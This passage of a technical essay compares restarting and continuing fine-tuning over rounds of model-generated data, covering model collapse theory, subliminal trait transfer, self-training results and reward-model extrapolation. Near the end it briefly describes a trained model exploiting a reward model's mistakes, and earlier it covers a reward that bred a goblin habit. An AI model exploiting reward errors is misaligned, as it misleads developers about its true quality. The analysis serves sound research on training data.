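A restart discards earlier changes to the weights, but the new model still trains on data that earlier models helped make. An old checkpoint may have written an example, or an old reward model may have picked it from several samples. The example can contain faults from either model, and the new model can learn them even though it starts from the base model.

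OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes an example of this feedback. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI used a reward that happened to favour creature metaphors. Goblins and gremlins became more common in the model's samples, some of those samples went into supervised fine-tuning data, and training on them strengthened the habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. A search of that model's fine-tuning data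 found many mentions of goblins, and OpenAI resorted to a prompt telling its coding tool, Codex, to avoid creature language.

Nothing in that loop requires continued weights. Suppose that every round adds the same number of examples, that a model shows a habit as often as its training data do, and that a faulty selection step doubles the habit's frequency in the samples it keeps. The first batch, written by people, contains the habit once in 10,000 examples. If every round restarts from the base and trains on the newest batch alone, the rate doubles nine times by round ten and reaches 5.1%. If every round restarts on the accumulated dataset, the older batches dilute the newest one, and the rate $m_n$ in round $n$ follows

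$$m_n = \frac{(n-1)\,m_{n-1} + 2m_{n-1}}{n} = \frac{n+1}{n}\,m_{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_n = \frac{n+1}{2}\,m_1.$$

By round ten that gives 0.055%. Accumulating slows the growth enormously, but the habit keeps spreading until someone repairs the selection step.

### Model collapse in linear regression

Researchers have studied this data channel in isolation under the name of model collapse. They train a model on real data, sample from it, train a new model on the samples, and repeat. In the experiments that matter most here, every generation starts from fresh weights, so only the data can carry errors forward. (Errors that add up in the weights of a continued chain are a separate mechanism.)

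In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data, where each model trains only on its predecessor's samples, with accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data plus the samples from every generation so far. In repeated fine-tuning, replacing corresponds to restarting on the newest round and accumulating to restarting on the accumulated dataset.

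Their mathematical case is linear regression. Each of $T$ examples has $d$ input features, and its target is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights $w^*$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights by least squares. Every later generation keeps the same inputs and gets new targets from the latest fitted weights, with fresh noise. For the first model, the expected test error beyond the unavoidable noise is

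$$v = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

When each generation's data replaces the last, the previous model's weights serve as the ground truth for generation $i$, which adds an estimation error $e_i$. These errors are independent and each contributes $v$ to the test error, so the test error after $n$ generations is $nv$.

With accumulated data, all the batches share the same inputs, so the least-squares fit to the whole set is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to the previous model, $\hat w_{n-1}$. The newest batch on its own would give $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. Therefore

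$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n} = w^* + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{i}.$$

Squaring turns each factor of $1/i$ into $1/i^2$, and those squares have a finite sum:

$$E_n = v\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.645\,v.$$

A larger dataset doesn't explain the whole difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out a version in which each generation replaces the data but draws enough new samples to match the size of the accumulated set. The sum is then of $1/i$ rather than $1/i^2$, and it grows with the logarithm of $n$. In multiples of $v$, the test errors are:

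| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a set of matching size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that when each generation's data replaces the last, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the generation number to keep the error bounded. In the paper's example of estimating a mean, doubling the sample each generation keeps the error below twice that of the first estimate, but the tenth model then needs 512 times the original amount of data. An accumulated dataset would be ten times the original size by that point.

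Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the bound also holds beyond linear regression, for a large family of statistical models that includes logistic regression, when the datasets are large. It holds even though the original data make up only $1/n$ of the set by generation $n$.

For fine-tuning, the important assumption is that the errors average to zero. Suppose instead that each synthetic batch also shifts the estimate by a constant $b$, as a reward model that favors long answers might. With replaced data, the bias after $n$ generations is $(n-1)b$. With accumulated data, it is $b(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$, which reaches $1.93b$ after ten generations and $4.19b$ after a hundred, and grows without limit. So accumulating data controls random errors very well but systematic errors only partly. Xu and colleagues similarly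 conclude that, with replaced data, a substantial bias means the sample size must grow even faster.

### The same comparison with language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model sampled a new dataset of the same size, and the next model, newly initialised, trained for one pass on either the new stories alone or all the stories accumulated so far. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

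| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Fourth, replace with matching size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Training on the accumulated set even gave better results than training on the original data, which the linear theory doesn't predict. Extra training probably explains this, because one pass through a set four times as large takes four times as many steps. But the matched-size run also had the extra steps and still got worse, so the advantage over replacement must come from keeping the older data.

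Accumulating data worked less well with images. When the researchers trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces, test error still rose over the generations, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in broad traits such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

The row for temperature 0.3 shows how much the sampling settings matter. Temperature divides the log-odds between two tokens, so a temperature below 1 makes the likelier token even more likely. If a model fits its samples exactly and each generation samples at 0.8, the log-odds grow by 25% per generation. After ten generations in which new samples replace the old ones, a 60–40 split between two phrasings becomes 98–2, even if the reward and labels are correct.

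Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, ran the contrasting experiment, in which one model keeps its weights throughout. Starting with pretrained GPT-2, they repeatedly sampled a short sequence from the model at temperature 0.8 and updated the model on it, using no original text. In the run they print, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the model was repeating one sentence pattern by update 100 and collapsed completely at update 133. By then, its loss on its own output had fallen almost to zero, while its loss on Wikipedia text had risen. Collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and with larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

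At 200 tokens or fewer per sample, those 133 updates used at most about 27,000 tokens. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' chains that replaced their data each generation trained on hundreds of millions of tokens per generation, and their smallest GPT-2 still wrote mostly grammatical, if incoherent, sentences after ten generations. The comparison suggests that continuing from the last checkpoint speeds up degradation, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because Herel and Mikolov also updated on one sequence at a time, sampled at a lower temperature, and included no original data to limit the drift. A continued chain that trains on large, mixed batches should degrade far more slowly than theirs.

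### Does a plateau count as collapse?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't solve the problem. They too analyse linear regression, but they fix the synthetic share of the data at $p_2$ and let the total number of examples, $n$, grow. The synthetic targets come from wrong weights, and $c^2$ measures how wrong they are. When $n$ is large compared with the number of features,

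$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2 c^2.$$

More data shrinks only the first term. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but any fixed weight above zero leaves a floor, and the best weight approaches zero as the data grow. When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated stories, even moderate shares of generated stories slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected the improvement to level off eventually.

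According to the abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, but the formula gives a small effect at that share. With $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, which is poor synthetic data by the paper's standards, a 10% share sets the floor at 0.01, which real data alone would reach with 100 examples per feature. A 1% share sets it at 0.0001, which matters only with more than 10,000 examples per feature.

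This result is compatible with the $\pi^2/6$ bound. Error in the accumulated chain levels off at $1.645v$, so it doesn't grow without limit, which is the question Gerstgrasser and colleagues address. Further generations of data never reduce it below that level, which fits the finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that more data no longer help.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found this sort of confusion throughout the field. They read 28 papers on model collapse and counted eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare kinds of data. In one image experiment, a standard error measure doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that error is unlikely to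 rise catastrophically in realistic pretraining, where old data stay available and filtering improves. They expect models to lose some rare data, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer and a co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the review also defends their earlier position.

Their argument concerns pretraining, and fine-tuning differs in ways that can make the drift worse or milder. A fine-tuning set can consist mostly of model samples chosen by a flawed reward model. Drawing more samples won't reduce that flaw, so the fixed $c^2$ of Dohmatob and colleagues is a fair description of it. But a developer can check answers or have people reject bad ones, and a pretrained base has knowledge that the randomly initialised models lacked.

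Rare cases matter under either account. If one request in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and a model reproduces that rate exactly, a batch of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none. If such a batch replaces the earlier data, the next model has no example to learn from. An accumulated dataset still contains the original examples, though they make up a shrinking share of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

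Mentions of goblins are at least visible in the data, but a model can also pick up a trait from text with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that referred to the animal, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal. The preference transferred when both models shared a base, but not when they were initialised independently.

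A restart on old samples has the same structure. The earlier checkpoint that wrote the samples is the teacher, and the frozen base model it was trained from is the student. Restarting therefore separates the new model from earlier checkpoints less completely than it appears to. Continuing doesn't avoid the problem either, since the last checkpoint already has its own traits.

A short calculation shows why the topic of the text need not matter. Let the teacher's weights differ from the base by a small change $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights on whatever inputs the training uses. If the student starts at the base and reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step with learning rate $\eta$ is approximately $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap of that step with the teacher's own change is

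$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step can't point away from the teacher, even when the training inputs have nothing to do with the trait. Training on sampled tokens does the same thing with more noise. If the student has a different base, $J$ and the starting point differ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

More recent work has found some transfer without a shared base, though usually much less. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers biased towards an animal, varying how closely the teacher and student models were related. When both came from the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two shared initial weights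 but had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 47% did, with a median gain of 6 points. When both the initial weights and the order differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Identical models also had an advantage in a second model family, but a smaller one.

Tang and colleagues also replaced each number in the teacher's text with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher had used each number. The resulting sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in the other family. Deduplication or a search for suspicious examples would miss a signal spread across the whole dataset like this, but comparing word frequencies in each round's samples with those in human data might catch part of it.

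Other accounts place the signal elsewhere. As summarized in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking these mostly removes the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a single direction in its internal activations. That paper finds transfer only with low-rank training such as LoRA, but Tang and colleagues observed transfer when training all of Pythia's weights.

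Checking answers doesn't remove a teacher's bias from the data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teachers biased toward an animal write solutions to school mathematics problems, then discarded wrong answers and any mention of the animal. After training on the remaining solutions, five models were still more likely to name the animal, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Most of that came from Gemma 3 4B, which rose by 13.3 points. The other four averaged 0.8 points, and for two of them the uncertainty range included zero.

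Paraphrasing the prompts often failed to prevent the transfer. A KL penalty towards the base model, applied at full strength for the first of three epochs and then gradually reduced to zero, worked better. It cut the average rise from 3.3 to 0.9 points, while the gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Llama 3 8B lost more of its gain, 7.3 points. Applying the penalty late was less effective.

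The researchers deliberately gave all these teachers a strong bias, and none of the experiments ran a chain of restarts. It is still unknown how much an ordinary checkpoint passes on to its successors this way.

### Assembling the set

No experiment described here tests a complete recipe for building a fine-tuning set. The following procedure is inferred from the results, and its thresholds are starting points.

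Begin with a record for every item, written when the item enters the set:

```
prompt_id:    8841
written_by:   checkpoint, round 3
sampling:     temperature 1.0, 8 samples
selected_by:  reward model, round 2
labeller:     annotator 117
guidelines:   version 4
edited_from:  none
```

Each example's writer and selector need separate fields because either can introduce a fault. In the goblin case, a search by selector would find every example that the faulty reward had favoured, including those with no creature in them. A search for creature words would miss those examples and also return legitimate uses, which OpenAI found were the majority for "frog". The `edited_from` field matters when a newer model rewrites an old answer, since the rewrite may keep the old model's traits.

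The original human data should stay unchanged in every round's training set, because no checkpoint influenced it and the $\pi^2/6$ bound assumes it stays. Older model samples can also be worth keeping. Llama 2's fine-tuning went back to using samples from all rounds after using only those from the latest.

The next step is to remove exact duplicates and then near-duplicates, keeping the human-written version when it matches a model-written one. A checkpoint with little variety may write almost the same answer thirty times, which gives that answer thirty times the influence.

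The next step is to cap the number of items per prompt. Without a cap, if a model solves an easy problem in all eight attempts and a hard one in only one of eight, the easy problem gets eight times the weight. A cap of four reduces this to four times. Choosing four varied items from different rounds is safer than taking the four with the highest scores, which would favor whatever the reward model overrates.

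When the labelling guidelines change, a team can relabel a random sample of a few hundred old items under the new version. If the disagreements cluster in one category, only that category needs relabelling. If they are widespread and relabelling costs too much, the team can drop the old items from training. It should archive them rather than delete them, because nobody can reproduce a released model without its training data.

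### Weights and training steps

Equal weighting lets the human share shrink every round. Dey and Donoho's framework covers the general alternative, in which example $i$ has its own weight $\omega_i$ and training minimises

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,L(Z_i;\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on example $Z_i$. A simple choice is to fix the human share at $h$ and divide the remainder among the rounds. In the regression example with a constant bias $b$ per synthetic batch, the total bias then can't exceed

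$$\frac{1-h}{h}\,b.$$

The bound is $3b$ for a human share of 25% and $9b$ for 10%, however many rounds follow. Dohmatob and colleagues' floor remains, since a fixed synthetic share always leaves some error, but the bias no longer grows without limit. The bound assumes that each round adds the same amount of bias. If a selection step doubles a habit's frequency instead, the habit can still grow despite a 25% human share, because doubling its frequency in the other 75% of the data gives 150% of the previous rate.

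The number of training steps must grow with the dataset. With $N$ examples, a batch size of $B$ and an average of $k$ passes, a run takes $kN/B$ steps, and the learning-rate schedule should cover the same number. If the developer keeps the old step count, the average number of passes over each example falls every round, and a restart may look worse than it is merely because it stopped early. More steps also move the model further from the base, so the developer should use loss on held-out human data to decide when to stop. When compute is fixed, the developer can train on a constant-size sample of the accumulated set. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test loss appears to stabilise under that scheme, though no theory yet explains it.

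### A worked mixture

Suppose a developer has 5,000 human-written examples and four rounds of 20,000 model samples each. People wrote 5.9% of the 85,000 items, and the guidelines changed after round two.

| Source | Collected | After deduplication and cap | After guideline check | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 6.0 |
| Round 1 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 1.2 |
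| Round 2 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Round 3 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 20% | 1.5 |
| Round 4 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 | 30% | 2.1 |
| Total | 85,000 | 67,000 | 60,000 | 100% | 2.0 |

An average of two passes over 60,000 items makes 120,000 training examples, or 1,875 steps at a batch size of 64. Without round four, the set has 43,000 items and would take 1,344 steps. Training on all 60,000 items for only 1,344 steps would cut the average from 2.0 passes to 1.4.

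Six passes over the human examples may be too many. If the model starts to reproduce them word for word, or loss on held-out human data rises, the developer can lower their share to 15%, which reduces the passes to 3.6, or collect more human examples.

The developer can also use the shares to check the data before any training. Suppose a search finds an unwanted phrase in 2% of the round-three items, 4% of the round-four items and none of the others. The phrase will then appear in 0.20 × 2% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.6% of the training examples. Restarting on round four alone would raise that to 4%. Restarting on the mixture still teaches the phrase unless the developer removes those items and fixes whatever selected them.

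## Self-training on checked answers: what restarting and continuing achieved

On some tasks, developers can select training samples with a program instead of a reward model. The program compares a solution's final answer with the known one, or runs code against tests. Developers sample solutions to a set of problems, keep the ones that pass, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat with the new model. This loop is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or expert iteration. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe this filtering as a standard way to train agents that fix software, where a run counts as successful if its patch passes the tests.

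The check usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess passes too. Suppose that a model either knows how to solve a problem or guesses, that a guess is right with probability $g$, and that overall accuracy is $a$. Among the solutions that pass, the share of lucky guesses is

$$\frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

On five-way multiple-choice questions, where the chance of guessing correctly is $g = 0.2$, a model with 37% accuracy would be training on solutions of which 43% were lucky guesses. On problems with numerical answers, $g$ is close to zero, so checking the answer filters out guesses far better.

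### Where restarting came from

STaR made restarting from the base model common in this line of work. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a pretrained six-billion-parameter model. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a solution again, and left the hint out of the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, STaR reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give the answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, STaR reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers.

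The STaR paper restarts training to avoid overfitting, but reports no comparison to support this choice. Later papers give the same reason. For example, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Better, Faster* that continuing would cause overfitting, and cite STaR. They restart from the base model in each supervised round and train on a small seed dataset plus the newest correct solutions. When they train with DPO, however, they continue from the last checkpoint and also use it as the reference model.

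Even methods similar to STaR differ on whether to restart or continue. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten formal proofs in a loop it calls "STaR-like", but each round continues from the previous round's weights.

### ReST-EM: equal on the task, better elsewhere

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) compared the two procedures in *Beyond Human Data*. Their method, ReST-EM, simplifies an earlier method, ReST, which continues from the last checkpoint. ReST-EM restarts from the pretrained model in every round to limit drift from it. The researchers worried that a model could keep improving on the training task while losing its ability to do others.

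"Beyond Human Data" trained Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset, 7,500 training problems) and introductory programming (APPS, 2,342 problems). In each round it sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing on APPS, using PaLM 2-S*, a coding model. Scores on APPS were similar, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems that they did not train on. This is the main experimental support for restarting in self-training, but it covers only one model and one pair of programming tasks. They also report that training on more problems once gave a slightly worse result, which they say may be due to variance between runs. They say that repeating the experiment enough times to measure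 this variance would cost too much.

Restarting did not prevent overfitting either. Most of the gain on APPS came in the first round. Further rounds lowered scores on APPS and HumanEval, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems. If a model trained on these problems wrote solutions fitted closely to them, the next model may have overfit by training on those solutions, even though it started from the base model.

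On MATH, the later rounds helped. Accuracy was 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples, all from the pretrained model, reached only 40.3%. Sampling from an improved model therefore helped more than drawing extra samples from the pretrained one, even though each round of training restarted from the pretrained weights.

Gains often shrink after the first round or two. *OptProver* (2026), which trains a model to prove theorems, found its largest improvement in the first round and smaller ones later. Loops that stop early give little evidence about drift over many rounds.

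### AdaSTaR: continuing scores higher

Koh and colleagues recommended the opposite. They mainly aimed to find a better way to choose which problems to train on, but their baselines include restarted and continued versions of the same loop. They ran these on 11 combinations of three small pretrained models and six datasets.

They also varied the amount of training in each round. The original STaR schedule sets the number of training steps in advance, starting at 40 and growing by 20% per round. A version they call "Full" instead trains once on every correct solution from the newest round. The table gives the best test accuracy of each run, in percent.

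| Dataset and model | STaR schedule, restart | STaR schedule, continue | Full, restart | Full, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 72.2 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| CLadder (causal reasoning), Llama 3.2 3B | 53.4 | 94.2 | 53.8 | 94.2 |
| ANLI (whether one text implies another), Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 64.8 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
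| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0 | 71.5 | 57.5 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 3B | 76.0 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.4 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| SVAMP, Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.5 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma 7B | 82.0 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 84.6 |
| ANLI, Gemma 7B | 62.4 | 62.0 | 43.8 | 61.8 |
| SVAMP, Gemma 7B | 87.0 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| Mean of all 11 | 73.6 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
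| Mean without CLadder | 75.6 | 77.5 | 69.2 | 77.3 |

The paper reports that continuing raised mean accuracy across all 11 combinations from 73.6% to 79.0% with the STaR schedule and from 67.8% to 78.8% with Full. It also cut compute, measured in FLOPs, by 16.4% and 37.9% respectively. These savings are calculated from the total compute across all 11 combinations, counted up to each run's best round, so the largest runs dominate them. Almost three quarters of the 16.4% saving comes from Gemma on ANLI, and continuing used more compute in three of the 11 combinations.

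A single dataset, CLadder, also accounts for 68% of the accuracy gap for the STaR schedule. Among the six combinations in the paper's main results (the first six rows), continuing leads by an average of 8.4 points with CLadder and 1.9 points without it. Over the full set, the gap without CLadder is also 1.9 points. Continuing is ahead in eight of the ten remaining combinations, so it probably has a real but small advantage. Most of the individual gaps could be noise. The difference between two independent scores on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and every run used the same random seed.

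CLadder's questions have yes-or-no answers, so an accuracy of 53.4% is barely better than guessing. By the formula above, 87% of the solutions that pass the check at that accuracy would be correct by luck, compared with 6% at an accuracy of 94.2%. Once a model begins to learn the task, its training data quickly become cleaner, which helps it learn more, so runs tend to either improve sharply or stay near chance. All the restarted methods on CLadder stayed below 54%. Most of the continued methods improved sharply, but B-STaR finished at 52.8% and a continued variant of AdaSTaR without its curriculum at 52.4%. Continuing seems to make sharp improvement more likely without guaranteeing it, but with one seed per method, the size of that effect is unknown.

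### How long a restart gets to train

The gap with Full is harder to dismiss because it is still 8.1 points without CLadder. Much of it may come from training length, since Full trains a restarted model for less time.

Under the STaR schedule, a restarted model in round $t$ has trained for $40 \times 1.2^{t-1}$ steps since leaving the base. A continued model has trained for the sum of all rounds so far. The ratio between them is

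$$\frac{\text{continued steps}}{\text{restarted steps}} = \frac{200\,(1.2^{t}-1)}{40 \times 1.2^{t-1}} = 6\,(1 - 1.2^{-t}).$$

By round ten the continued model has had about five times as much training as the restarted one, and the ratio never exceeds six. Full makes one pass over the correct solutions each round, so if their number stays roughly constant, the ratio reaches ten by round ten and twenty by round twenty.

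This problem can be severe on SVAMP, which has 800 training problems. With one correct solution for each and a batch size of eight, a Full restart takes at most 100 steps. The listed settings include a 100-step warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its final value. If every round repeats the warm-up, a Full restart on SVAMP ends by the time the learning rate reaches that value. By comparison, a restart in round 20 of the STaR schedule, the schedule's best round on SVAMP with Llama, takes about 1,280 steps.

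Both of those runs restart from the base model, but one scores 71.0% and the other 57.5%. With Gemma, the same change lowers a restarted model's score by 19.5 points on SVAMP and 18.6 points on ANLI, but barely affects the continued model's scores. This suggests that restarting is not itself the problem, because it would have lowered the scores of both restarted versions about equally.

Koh and colleagues also ran their own scaled-down version of ReST-EM that samples 11 solutions per problem and keeps up to three. It restarts too, but each round has more data than Full. With Gemma it scored 82.5% on SVAMP and 62.2% on ANLI, recovering most or all of the loss. Extra data and training can therefore make up for restarting, though they required more compute.

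The original ReST-EM trains each round for as long as reward on a validation set keeps improving, so a restarted model has a chance to finish learning before it is evaluated. That difference alone could explain why restarting matched continuing on APPS but did clearly worse in the Full runs.

### In-task accuracy and transfer

The two papers also measure different things. Koh and colleagues report in-task accuracy, meaning accuracy on unseen problems from the dataset used in training. ReST-EM's case for restarting is based on transfer, meaning accuracy on other tasks. Both papers could be right, because a continued model could gain two points in-task while becoming less accurate on other tasks.

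Other experiments suggest that reward can keep rising during long training after test results have stopped improving. In the reinforcement learning runs that motivate *RLoop* (2025), reward on the training task rose steadily for over 700 steps. Accuracy on other test sets stalled or fell at around step 140, as did the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. A developer who tracked only the reward would have trained for hundreds of steps too long.

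Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the effect of the self-training loop more cleanly. He trained a LoRA on Qwen3-4B-Base to solve counting problems. One arm sampled solutions from the base model and trained once. The other ran three rounds, sampling from the current model and continuing the same LoRA in each. Both arms drew 14,016 samples from the same 73 problems. The three-round arm scored 3.2 points higher on similar problems (70.1% against 66.9%) but only 0.3 points higher on longer, harder ones. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from −3.5 to +3.8 points, so the gain on harder problems could be as large as the gain on similar ones. Chaudhry did not test restarting from the base model each round, so it is unknown whether that would have transferred better.

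Self-training can also preserve general ability or improve performance on new kinds of task. Singh and colleagues found no major loss on a broad suite of reasoning tasks after ReST-EM. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), two rounds of expert iteration on a 27-billion-parameter model raised success on three held-out kinds of simulated discovery task from 39.4% to 51.4%, while its score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 179 out of 198. Most of the gain came from one of the three kinds, a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin.

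Continuing from the last checkpoint may also make scores fall after their peak, but early stopping hides any such decline. Koh and colleagues give each run a large budget and report its best round. If one chain peaks in round ten and then declines, while another reaches the same peak and stays there, both get the same result. The paper's dataset table lists only training and test sets, so the researchers apparently also used the test set to choose the best round. Reporting the best round is a reasonable way to measure how good a method can get, but a developer who has to release a model every month also needs to know what happens after the peak.

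### Restarting on everything solved so far

Neither comparison tests restarting from the base model and training on the solutions from all rounds, which is what many developers mean by "retrain from base". All the restarted runs train only on the newest round's solutions, so a restarted model loses both the earlier solutions and the weights trained on them, while a continued model keeps some of what it learned from those solutions.

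This matters most for hard problems, because the model solves them only occasionally. In one of Koh and colleagues' runs on ARC-Challenge, the loop trained on hard problems once or twice in ten rounds and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. If a problem enters the training data in two of ten rounds, a restarted model has a 20% chance of having trained on it. A model continued through all ten rounds has trained on it twice, though it may have forgotten some of what it learned. Restarting on the accumulated dataset would include the problem in every round after the model first solved it.

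Accumulating solutions across rounds might also help on a dataset like CLadder. Lucky guesses should vary from round to round, while sound solutions to the same kind of question share a pattern, so pooling the rounds would give a restarted model more examples of that pattern. But if the guesses share a bias, such as a preference for "yes", pooling would preserve it.

Recent studies have tried both restarting and continuing with data accumulated across rounds, but none seems to compare the two directly. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) continued from the last checkpoint. They gave Qwen3 4B 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, checked its plans with a program, and kept valid plans from every round. If several rounds solved the same puzzle, they kept only the shortest plan, because training on several plans per puzzle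 made results worse. After five rounds, the model solved almost three times as many puzzles as at the start in two of the domains and five times as many in the third. Training and testing used the same puzzles, so these figures show how far the loop can add to its own solutions but are not evidence of transfer to new puzzles.

*Survival is the Only Reward* restarts on accumulated data instead. Each round generates 4,500 new examples and adds 500 older ones from a public question-and-answer dataset, chosen because the base model had probably seen them in pretraining. The paper describes this as a way to train indefinitely without risking catastrophic forgetting. But each new LoRA can still cause forgetting of its own, so the 500 older examples are a sensible precaution.

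Some developers restart only between training stages. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) first trains a model with reinforcement learning, then samples four solutions per question from it and filters them. It then trains the pretraining checkpoint on the filtered solutions and starts a second stage of reinforcement learning from the resulting model. This discards the weights from the first stage but keeps whatever reasoning appears in the filtered solutions.

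A test that could settle the matter would compare restarting and continuing on the same problems, each with the newest data alone and with accumulated data. Each of the four arms would train until validation performance stopped improving, and the researchers would report in-task accuracy and transfer for both the last and best rounds, over several seeds. If short training and lost data explain most of Koh and colleagues' gap, restarting on the accumulated dataset should close it. If continuing still leads in-task, the old weights must be supplying something that the saved solutions lack. The researchers would also need to repeat the HumanEval experiment with accumulated data, because a larger set of solutions to the same problems might bring back the overfitting that restarting was supposed to prevent.

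## Repeated training on human preferences: what restarting and continuing achieved

A reward model learns people's preferences from one set of answers and can misjudge answers unlike them. This makes it less dependable than a program that checks answers, which applies the same test however much the model being trained changes. Longer training with such a program mostly gives the model more time to learn, but with a reward model it also gives the model more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Continuing from the last checkpoint carries the effects of that exploitation into the next round.

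### Why the reward model needs fresh comparisons

Suppose that training narrows a policy to a set of answers that had total probability $q$ under the initial model, without changing their relative probabilities. The policy's KL divergence from the initial model is then $D = \ln(1/q)$. If people originally compared $N$ answers from the initial model, the expected number that resemble the policy's current answers is

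$$Nq = Ne^{-D}.$$

A dataset of 44,000 comparisons, or 88,000 answers, contains about 590 relevant answers at a divergence of 5 nats from the initial model, four at 10 nats and practically none at 25. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run by Anthropic in which the average ratio between an answer's probability after and before training exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. At that distance, a reward model fitted to the initial model's answers is extrapolating.

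Extrapolation alone would be tolerable if the errors stayed the same size. Say that a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with variances $v_t$ and $v_e$. Among answers with score $s$, the average true quality is

$$\frac{v_t}{v_t+v_e}\,s.$$

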